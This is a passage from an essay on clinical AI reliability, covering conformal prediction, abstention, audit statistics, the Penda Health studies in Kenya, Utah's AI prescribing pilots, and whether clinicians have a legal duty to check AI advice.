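P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 0.90

If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the correct answer is in the set. The share of sets that contain the correct answer is called coverage. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will produce larger sets, and a set that lists every option doesn't help the clinician choose.

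The guarantee holds on average over similar cases. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 900 need the usual dose and 100 fall under an exception. If the sets contain the right dose for 855 of the 900 and 45 of the 100, coverage is 90%, but 55 of the 100 patients under the exception get a set without the right dose. The woman who weighs 58 kg is one of those 100, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to whether her set contains the right dose. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* found a real imbalance of this kind when a GPT model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Coverage was above 90% overall but notably too low among the patients who survived.

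The guarantee can also fail when the patients change. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict kidney disease, the target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% when the researchers tested the models on a different patient population. These were not language models, but the guarantee rests on the same assumption for any model. The paper suggests treating such a drop as a warning that a model is being used outside its valid domain. This is sensible, but a hospital can measure coverage only once it knows the correct answers for some of its new patients.

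Free-text advice adds a difficulty because it has no fixed list of options to score. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that a correct answer can take many equivalent forms. Some methods loosen the definition of a correct answer to handle this, but the guarantee may then cover incomplete or misleading answers.

### Abstention

When an answer is doubtful, a system can abstain by refusing to answer or referring the case to a human. A rule can trigger abstention when the entropy is high or the conformal set contains more than one option. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* shows the drawbacks of abstention in an image classifier. The classifier accepted 32.4% of cases from its original source and was right on 97.9% of those. On images from a different dataset, it accepted only 11.5% and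 was right on 93.0% of those. It abstained more often on unfamiliar images, as it should, but its accuracy still fell, and almost nine in ten cases were left for someone else to assess.

A developer can also let the model abstain. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key details from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. In a sample that human reviewers assessed, the models abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where the reviewers thought they should have, and the reviewers agreed with 71.4% of the abstentions. These percentages match 5 of 38 cases and 5 of 7 abstentions, so the sample may have been very small. In the full test, removing the details raised the models' measured uncertainty much less than adding the option to abstain did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

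Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this replacement for only 19.2% of questions, and its average stated confidence fell from 80.9% to 69.1%. The test is somewhat unfair because the questions still contained all their original information, so a model could reasonably reject the replacement as false. But the share of questions GPT-5 answered wrongly with high confidence rose from 3.4% to 18.6%, so its confidence did not fall nearly enough.

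Given these results, a fixed check for a recent weight would be more dependable in the apixaban case than any measure of the model's uncertainty.

### When the wording of a case changes

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary when the question stays the same, but answers can also change when clinicians or patients phrase the same case differently. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with cases in which a model had to decide whether a patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases, swapping or removing the patient's gender or making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Ten physicians assessed many of the same cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority view of three physicians on the original version counted as the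 correct answer.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the tone became more colourful, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B.

A rewrite might accidentally change something clinically important. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, and compared each rewritten case with its own original. These are the average changes in accuracy across all four kinds of rewrite:

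| | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

MedGemma was the most stable model but the least accurate on the original cases, so stability, like consistency, does not guarantee accuracy. All five models are much less capable than the best current ones, which may be less sensitive.

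A model could give the same answer all ten times it is asked about a case, then give another answer all ten times when the case is reworded. Semantic entropy would be zero for both wordings. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions, which would reveal this instability but require more queries. A clinician can do a crude version by asking again in neutral language and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A change is a good reason to look further, but an unchanged recommendation may still be wrong, because some errors don't depend on wording.

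### Ranking answers for review

Uncertainty scores can justify checking some answers before others. Because only the order matters, the scores need to discriminate between right and wrong answers but need not be calibrated. A hospital with a fixed number of review hours will usually catch more errors by starting with the most uncertain answers than by picking at random, provided it has tested the score on the kinds of questions it uses the model for.

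The order should also reflect what an error would do. A 2% chance of a fatal overdose deserves attention before a 20% chance of recommending a slightly less effective skin cream. One reasonable rule is to rank answers by

expected harm = probability of error × harm if wrong

This rule requires calibration, because if a model's estimated chance of error is 2% when the true chance is 10%, dangerous answers will rank too low on the list. Someone must also estimate the harm, which none of these scores measure.

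A low uncertainty score does not justify skipping the check on a particular patient's treatment. It shows that the model gives the same answer repeatedly or assigns it a high probability, and either can happen even when the model hasn't been given the patient's weight. If a hospital reviews only the uncertain answers, it also won't know how often the confident ones are wrong. To find out, it has to check a random sample of those as well.

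## Testing the system in place of checking every answer

A doctor can rely on a hospital laboratory's potassium result without repeating the test because the laboratory's staff tested the method before using it on patients, regularly run samples with known values, and know roughly how far off the results can be. This is validation, which means testing a system over many cases to learn how often it fails and in what ways. If hospitals could validate clinical language models equally well, clinicians might have good grounds for relying on AI advice without checking each answer, and the argument for a duty to check would lose one of its premises.

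### From an error rate to one answer

An error rate is an average over many answers. It applies to a particular answer only if the clinician knows of nothing that makes an error more or less likely in that case. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of apixaban in 1% of cases. The input lacks the patient's weight in 3% of cases, and the model gets 30% of those wrong but only about 0.1% of the rest. A clinician who can see that the weight is missing faces a 30% risk of error, so the 1% average does not justify skipping the check.

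Doctors treat laboratory results the same way. If a patient who seems well has an alarming potassium level, the doctor often repeats the test, because blood cells that burst in the tube can raise the reading.

A known error rate can therefore take the place of a check only under certain conditions:

1. Someone has measured how often the system is wrong, using cases like the ones it now handles.
2. The patient resembles the patients in the test.
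3. The clinician is using the version that was tested.
4. Someone keeps measuring, in case the error rate changes.

A potassium test meets these conditions fairly easily because it measures one thing and reports one number. A clinical language model accepts any question a clinician types, its answer can be wrong in many ways, and the vendor may replace the model within months.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

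Some of the most detailed evidence on a system in daily use comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the clinician's notes to a language model and returned advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. It ran on GPT-4o. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the only change to the tool during those months was the addition of one type of request.

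The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 responses, or 3.4% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). In 14 of these, the model misidentified a drug or expanded an abbreviation wrongly, such as reading FGC as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". Eight responses contradicted the clinician's notes, and another eight misinterpreted a measurement, such as by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal when it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The reviewers did not explain the other 20 clearly enough for them to be classified.

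Potentially harmful advice appeared in 115 responses (7.8%), making it more than twice as common as hallucination. The reviewers considered the safety concern major in 37 of those responses (2.5% of the total). The most common problems were unsuitable medicines (54 responses) and the omission of an important possible diagnosis (37). Yet the reviewers rated 99% of the responses as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines. A hospital that measured only hallucinations or guideline agreement would have judged the tool safer than the reviewers did.

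The clinicians' own notes were worse. Before the clinicians consulted the model, 547 of the 1,469 records (37%) had safety concerns, usually about medication or a missed diagnosis. The model often gave useful advice on these, but clinicians reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 (about 22%). By contrast, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on beneficial guidance.

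That comparison may exaggerate the difference. The researchers re-examined the major concerns and found that most were omissions, including cases where the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, and clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of all consultations. Inertia alone would lead them to ignore good advice and keep mistakes the model had endorsed.

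Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful recommendations, but they relied on patients' follow-up records and incident reports, which would miss a patient who got worse and went elsewhere for care.

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. It runs automatically while the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

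*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the second version's effect on patients, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were hospitalised or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

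The trial supports the use of this tool by clinicians who remain free to reject its advice. Because it tested the tool only under that condition, it does not show that the advice would be safe without their judgment. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians declined to follow the advice in 232.

### Which errors to count

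A hospital that measures error rates also has to distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, developed a method for separating them in notes that a language model writes from transcripts of consultations:

1. Two doctors compare every sentence of the note with the transcript. A sentence without support there is a hallucination.
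2. They also go through the transcript. A clinically relevant sentence that is missing from the note is an omission.
3. They mark an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.
4. A senior clinician settles disagreements.
5. The team grades how severe the risk from each major error is, with a scheme modelled on the certification of medical devices.

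The researchers applied this to 450 notes from 18 versions of their own software:

| | Sentences with the error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) | 286 (17%) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The percentages look small partly because they are per sentence. Clinicians sign whole notes, and there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. Some of the 18 versions were failed experiments, so these averages do not describe a finished product.

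The method suits notes well because the transcript contains everything that should be in them. Treatment advice has no equivalent source, so reviewers have to judge it against guidelines and their own experience, and their judgments can differ a lot. In the Kenyan safety study, most records had a single reviewer, and one of the about 30 panel members raised ten of the 37 major concerns.

### What a clean audit proves

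Suppose a hospital checks a random sample of n answers and finds no major errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean audit only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) notes that statisticians call this the rule of three.

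| Cases checked, with no errors | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | Above 10% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

A single error changes the result noticeably. With one error in 100 cases, rates of up to 4.7% remain plausible.

The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text that also explains when the formula fails. The auditor must fix the number of cases in advance, because someone who stops whenever the results look good will report too many clean audits. The cases must also be independent. An auditor learns less from a hundred answers to much the same question about one drug than from a hundred answers to unrelated questions.

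The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, a clean audit rules out only error rates above 3/(nd). For example, if reviewers notice half the errors, 100 clean cases rule out only rates above 6%. This is a serious limitation because, in experiments, clinicians often miss errors.

For example, Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases soon after the first version went live. It could not assess one and judged none of the other 99 responses unsafe. By the rule of three, that rules out unsafe advice in more than 3% of cases. The later panel found potentially harmful advice in 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of 99 clean cases in the first audit would have been about one in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, and the cases may have differed too.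 The audit is more consistent with the panel's 2.5% rate for major concerns, at which 99 clean cases would occur about 8% of the time.

Under the same rule, the absence of adverse outcomes also proves little. Clinicians had at least partly adopted harmful advice in 67 cases, and follow-up found no adverse outcomes. Even if the follow-up missed nothing, that result is compatible with harm in up to 4.4% of such cases.

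### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that uses this kind of evidence to decide how closely physicians must supervise an AI. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. In the first stage, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the final stage, physicians check only a sample.

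Accounts of the sampling differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample in the final stage, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) puts the sample at 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case involving a side effect or escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

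If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they could rule out an error rate above 3%. After 500 clean reviews, they could rule out rates above 0.6%. But the agreement target allows some disagreement. An AI that matched the physicians on 95 of the first 100 prescriptions would pass, and its true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. Some disagreements will be reasonable differences of opinion, but a physician who sees the AI's choice before judging it may also approve a prescription she would not have written. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, but that figure has the same weakness if they saw the recommendations first.

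The rule about serious adverse events is strict but unlikely to detect a rare danger. If the AI's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious harm among 500 patients would be 61%. At the same rate, about 100 of every 100,000 patients would be seriously harmed.

The pilot is still a sensible place to try this approach because the AI's task is narrow. It uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose only from preapproved treatments. It treats adults, prescribes no oral medication and does not cover severe acne. Most mistakes should therefore do little harm, and the cases are similar enough that results from the first few hundred help predict results for the next few hundred. A hospital could learn much less about a chatbot's next answer from five hundred good answers to whatever questions doctors happened to ask it.

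People can disagree about whether a pilot should continue even when incidents have been mild. Since January 2026, another Utah pilot has let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the US law firm Hooper Lundy, reported incidents posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" when compared with supervising clinicians' decisions. The firm's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board still recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a refill decision met the standard of care.

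### Rare harms and small groups

An overall error rate is least informative about the most serious errors. Serious harm is rare in primary care, so even the Kenyan trial, with more than 9,000 patients, could not measure it precisely. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. They warn that observing no difference does not prove that care with the tool is equally safe.

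Dividing the patients into groups makes the samples smaller still. Suppose a hospital audits 500 apixaban recommendations and finds no errors. This rules out an overall error rate above 0.6%. If only 50 of those patients qualified for a reduced dose, the audit rules out error rates above about 6% for patients like the 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg. If five qualified because of low weight, it rules out only rates above 45% for that group.

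*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) found this problem in an audit of software that chooses actions from images of skin lesions. The software made severe errors in 0.87% of the test cases overall. The upper bound on the severe error rate was 4.88% for melanoma, which had 302 cases in the safety audit, and 21.56% for squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, which had only 42. With a limit of 5%, the audit could certify the software overall and for melanoma, but not for squamous cell carcinoma. The software may have performed well on that cancer, but there were too few cases to tell.

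A hospital can deal with this by auditing more cases from small, high-risk groups than a random sample would contain. But it has to know which groups to look for, and it will not know to look for patients taking two uncommon drugs that interact unexpectedly.

Agreement with physicians also hides any mistakes the model shares with them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes recording whether the clinician and the model were each right in every audited case, judged against an independently established answer. In its hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven. An audit that treated the clinicians' answers as correct could miss up to 15 of the model's 75 errors, and these are the errors a clinician is least likely to catch in practice.

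### When the system changes

An audit describes only the version that reviewers tested. Small changes can have large effects, and a change that seems likely to improve accuracy can reduce it. When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract the facts from a transcript before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 in an earlier version to 25 in the same number of notes, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. A different change, to the instructions and the template, cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The researchers knew which change helped only because they repeated the test after each one.

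A thorough study can take so long that the version it tested is replaced before the results are published. The safety review of the first version of Penda's system came out in March 2026, when the clinics had already been using the second version for over a year. Newer models are usually better, so error rates from an old version will often overstate those of its replacement, but a model that is better on average may not be better for every group of patients.

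Hospitals can test each update by running the new version on a stored set of old cases with known answers. This quickly exposes large failures, although those cases may not reflect current patients. Penda's software has what its developers call a shadow mode, in which the model analyses live consultations and records its advice without showing it to the clinician. Korom and colleagues used this mode to compare the two groups of clinicians. A hospital could also use it to audit a new version on current patients before anyone relied on it.

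After the initial validation, someone has to keep sampling the system's answers. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 random answers a month and investigates whenever it finds two or more errors. If an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, this rule has a 60% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month. It would also trigger one in about 9% of months when the error rate was still 0.5%. A larger sample with a higher threshold could detect more real increases and raise fewer false alarms, but it would take more of the clinicians' time that validation is supposed to save.

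The Kenyan safety study recommends continuous monitoring like that for new drugs, but its researchers doubt that developers and health systems will take on the burden unless regulators require it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and provides for outside auditors to validate its statistics.

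Good validation changes what a clinician needs to check. If a hospital has tested an apixaban tool on enough patients with low weight, kept the version fixed and continued to check samples of its answers, a doctor gains little by rereading the drug label for each patient. She still has to check that the tool has the patient's current weight, creatinine and medicines, because its error rate was measured on patients whose details were complete. Checking these details takes less time and knowledge than verifying the dose, but it is possible only because the question is narrow enough for the hospital to know in advance which details the tool needs.

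## Does reasonable care require the clinician to check?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, issued in July 2026, includes professionals who fail to check a system's output for errors among its examples of those who lack reasonable care. The taskforce is an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. The statement does not bind judges, but they may well follow it. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that, according to the taskforce, English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

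That example does not mean that clinicians must check every output. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the Taskforce's statement to clinical negligence and quotes its view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Whether a clinician should have checked a given answer therefore depends on the reasons for checking it. The argument for a general duty to check rests on three assumptions: that a competent clinician needs good grounds for relying on advice, that with AI those grounds come from checking, and that clinicians who check will usually find the error.

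### Grounds other than checking

The least controversial part is that the clinician needs good grounds for relying on the advice. Berz writes that what matters in the end is whether the clinician had reason to trust the machine, not just whether it was right. But those reasons need not come from examining the advice. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* describes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's view that another person's word is a kind of evidence. A listener can weigh it by what she knows about the speaker, such as whether a doctor knows the research and admits the limits of that knowledge. On this view, a patient can have excellent grounds for following medical advice that she could never check.

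Clinicians rely on one another in much the same way. According to LSU Law Center's description of American law, a doctor can usually treat a consultant's admission to the hospital's staff as adequate proof of competence, unless there is reason for suspicion. A surgeon can typically accept any anaesthetist from the group that serves the hospital. The doctor in charge is still responsible for the patient, and cannot defend a wrong order by saying that a consultant suggested it.

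Courts have accepted reliance on written sources too. In *Mueller v. Mueller* (1974), South Dakota's highest court reasoned that a busy modern physician has no choice but to rely on a drug manufacturer's instructions. But in *Spensieri v. Lasky* (1999), New York's highest court held that an entry in the Physicians' Desk Reference, a compendium of drug information, could not establish the standard of care by itself, because so much depends on the individual patient. The two decisions are compatible. A doctor can rely on the apixaban label for the usual dose and its exceptions, but she has to work out which applies to her patient.

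Human experts and laboratories also make mistakes. California Healthline's *Should Patients Seek a Second Opinion for Pathology Results?* cites older research at Johns Hopkins, which found serious errors in about 1.4% of pathology cases, such as a diagnosis of cancer when the tumour was benign. The rate was 5.1% for biopsies of the female reproductive organs. In a 2014 report on malpractice cases involving diagnosis, the insurer CRICO found that more than one in four involved a breakdown in testing. Even so, few people would call a surgeon negligent for relying on a pathologist's report without examining the slides before operating.

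*When Doctors and AI Interact* turns this practice into a general rule, the "principle of confidence". People who work together may assume the others are doing their part properly, and need not keep checking until concrete signs suggest otherwise. The rule would let a doctor rely on an AI system's diagnosis unless she was using the system outside its authorised scope or had serious and specific doubts about it.

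The paper admits that this assumes the system is normally reliable, and that a doctor may not notice the signs of an error unless she examines the output. In the apixaban case, for example, the only sign of a mistake was the woman's weight, which the answer did not mention.

### How a model differs from a colleague or a laboratory

The usual reply is that laboratories have known error rates and colleagues have to answer for their mistakes, whereas language models come with neither assurance. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, develop this reply using the example of AI that reads retinal images, where the evidence for AI is unusually strong. They accept that regulatory clearance, hospital adoption and published accuracy figures are good reasons to trust the people and institutions behind a system, but deny that any of these justifies relying on its output for a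 particular patient.

They argue in part that a doctor can question a colleague. They describe a study of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital, where the AI regularly disagreed with the radiologists' readings. In one department, the radiologists worked to relate the AI's claim to their own. In the other two, they accepted or dismissed the output without engaging with it. Radiologists reading a chest CT scan could scroll through neighbouring slices and compare earlier images, while those reading a single hand X-ray had almost no other information to use.

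A language model can reply to questions, but its replies are poor evidence. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?" lowered overall diagnostic accuracy, because the models abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. A colleague asked the same question can look at the scan again, and she risks her reputation if she is careless.

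Clinicians rely on a potassium analyser even though they cannot question it or hold it professionally accountable. Accountability is one source of reliability, and it also gives an injured patient someone to sue, but a clinician can have good grounds for relying on a tool without it if the tool has been tested well enough.

Hanhart and Zohar also point out that a radiologist's mistakes are largely unrelated from one patient to the next, while a model fails the same groups of patients in every hospital that uses it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to predict a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of septic patients when outside researchers tested it. Errors repeated across hospitals can do far more damage in total, but they are also easier to discover because every hospital can learn from one good audit. It therefore matters to the clinician whether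 anyone has done that audit.

Their remaining objection is that accuracy figures describe a population, whereas the doctor must decide for one patient. That objection would also count against the pathologists' 1.4% and the trial evidence behind nearly every drug, since these are averages too. Clinicians handle this by asking whether their patient differs in a relevant way from the people studied, and they can do the same with a well-tested AI tool.

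The premise that only checking gives a clinician good grounds for relying on an AI recommendation is false as a general claim. It is close to true of a general chatbot, because nobody knows the chatbot's error rate for any given question a clinician types. It is much less convincing for a narrow tool that a hospital has tested thoroughly and keeps testing.

### When institutions have vetted the tool

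Berz works out a legal version of this idea in the *Medical Law Review*. She asks when doctors may or must use diagnostic AI, and when they must follow its output. Higher average accuracy is not enough to create either duty. On her account, a duty to use a tool can arise only if it meets three conditions:

1. Regulators have approved it, and the doctor can lawfully use it for this patient.
2. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, has endorsed it.
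3. Clinicians have enough information about its purpose, its data and its limits to judge when to use it.

Once a tool meets these conditions, a doctor who does not use it has to explain why. Acceptable reasons might be that the tool was unavailable, the patient had refused it, or the case fell outside what it was designed for, but unease alone would not be enough.

A doctor has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the doctor can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. For a tumour risk of 0.72, for example, the screen might show how much the lesion's size and growth contributed to the estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data.

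Berz gives several reasons for not relying on average accuracy. An AI system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor using it. A system can also improve results overall while making them worse for people with rare conditions or for minorities underrepresented in its data. And a doctor has to be able to justify a decision with reasons others can understand.

The same conditions help a doctor who follows AI advice that turns out to be wrong. Her example is a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour, so the doctor does not investigate further. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would be reasonable on the face of it. The doctor would lose some of this protection if they used the tool outside its intended scope, if nobody had validated it for similar patients, or if other findings contradicted its result. If the consequences are grave and the system gives no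 discernible reason for its conclusion, the doctor may have to investigate further. If an examination or a laboratory result independently confirms the conclusion, the doctor can rely on it even if the system's workings are obscure.

A doctor therefore does not always have to check, because endorsement provides some of the grounds that checking would otherwise have to supply.

The requirement that doctors understand each output is the most debatable part. Berz observes that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they know the drugs met clear standards of safety and efficacy, and adds that the current validation of AI gives no such assurance. That is a good argument for better validation, but if AI tools met similar standards, it is not obvious why doctors would also need an explanation of every output. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* replies that deferring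 to AI would mean letting practical reasons prevail over scientific understanding. But doctors have often done that, using effective treatments long before anyone knew how they worked. Explanations can also make clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice.

### Whether this covers language models

Although Berz excludes generative models from her article, her conditions extend to language models in part.

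Approval and endorsement both depend on a defined use. Regulators can approve a product for calculating anticoagulant doses, and NICE can assess whether it works. They can do little to approve or assess a chatbot that takes any question, particularly if its developer does not offer it as a medical device. Berz regards the use of an unapproved device as strong evidence of breach, but a doctor who uses a chatbot like a search engine may not be using a medical device, so the evidence of breach is weaker.

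Understanding the output is harder still. The techniques she recommends show which part of an image or which measurement led to a prediction. There is no convenient equivalent for a long written answer, and a model's explanation of its own advice is just more generated text. Citations come closest, but they help only if the clinician reads the sources, which is a form of checking.

She also suggests that a doctor might be negligent to use an AI system known to give inconsistent outputs because of randomness in how it runs. Taken literally, this would make almost any use of a language model suspect. A more workable test is whether the variation changes the advice or only the wording.

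Her argument against a duty to follow AI therefore extends easily to chatbots, so a doctor need not follow one just because it scores better than most doctors on average. But her argument that reliance can be reasonable extends only to products that someone has tested and endorsed for a particular task. With any other language model, the clinician has no institutional grounds for relying on the answer and must find other grounds, usually by checking it. The duty to check is therefore heaviest when clinicians ask general models open-ended questions, and those answers are also the hardest to check.

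### Checks that seldom work

*Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (2024) notes that the difficulty of verifying a model's recommendations complicates adherence to the standard of care. This is a serious problem because checks usually failed in the experiments on error detection. A duty to carry out such checks protects few patients and mainly produces a record that they were done. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, similarly say that a clinician's nominal power to override AI that monitors women in labour is not enough if staffing, time pressure or the design of the screen makes critical review unrealistic.

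One solution is to hold clinicians responsible only for errors they could have found. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* distinguishes ordinary hallucinations, which it treats as detectable by a competent clinician during normal work, from outputs with deceptive features such as fabricated citations or false signals of confidence. The principle is sensible, but deceptive features seem to be a poor test of whether a clinician could have found an error. A clinician can often expose a fabricated citation with one click, while an omission with no deceptive features, such as the missing weight criterion, may be almost impossible to spot by reading.

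The low detection rates are also weak evidence of how well the best available checks work. Most come from clinicians who read an answer and judged whether it seemed right, often without an independent source. Looking up the patient's current weight and comparing it with the drug label would catch nearly every error like the apixaban one. A court could reasonably expect that specific check while accepting that a general instruction to "verify the output" achieves little.

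### Declining to use the tool

A clinician who has no effective way to check an answer can still choose not to ask the AI for one. Doctors already reason this way when an internist who cannot perform an endoscopy refers the patient to someone who can. This reasoning also fits the taskforce's approach. According to Clyde & Co, a professional who does not understand an AI tool well enough will be more vulnerable to the argument that she could not have exercised reasonable care. Her mistake would then be relying on the tool, not failing to find its error.

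This reply is strong when the clinician can consult something better, such as a specialist on the telephone or a clear guideline, but much weaker when her realistic alternative is her own unaided judgement and the tool is better than she is.

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, if all 46 physicians had declined to use the system because they could not reliably detect its errors, they would have avoided 23 new mistakes but left 110 old ones uncorrected. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, and the comparison could look different if the new mistakes were more dangerous than the old ones. But justifying a rule that required these physicians to decline would have taken some evidence that they were.

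Declining to use AI may not always be legally safe either. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. Clyde & Co explain that, under the *Bolitho* test, the radiologist might face criticism if that choice did not withstand logical analysis. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes doctors as legally exposed both for following wrong advice and for failing to use an accurate tool. The risk from not using AI is still small for general chatbots because, as Berz concludes, doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. For now, the legally safest choice for a doctor may not be the best one for her patients.

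A clinician can sometimes avoid the dilemma by using the model only to suggest possible diagnoses, then acting on those she can confirm with a test or a guideline. This keeps much of the benefit, but she loses any good advice she cannot confirm.

### When a check is worth its cost

The American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula, B < PL. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L. Checking AI advice needs a slightly longer version, because a check finds only some errors and can also lead a clinician to reject correct advice. A check is worthwhile if

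C < (d × p × L) − (w × (1 − p) × M)

where

- C is the cost of the check, including any delay to treatment
- p is the probability that the advice is wrong
- d is the probability that the check finds the error and leads to the right decision
- L is the average loss when a clinician follows wrong advice
- w is the probability that the check leads the clinician to override correct advice
- M is the average loss when that happens.

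The figures below are invented, and are based on a clinician's time costing £2 a minute and the check taking two minutes. The loss for apixaban is an average over all patients who get the wrong dose, most of whom would come to no harm.

| Invented example | How often to apply a mild steroid cream | Dose of apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the advice is wrong (p) | 4% | 2% |
| Probability that the check corrects an error (d) | 60% | 60% |
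| Loss from wrong advice (L) | £100 | £10,000 |
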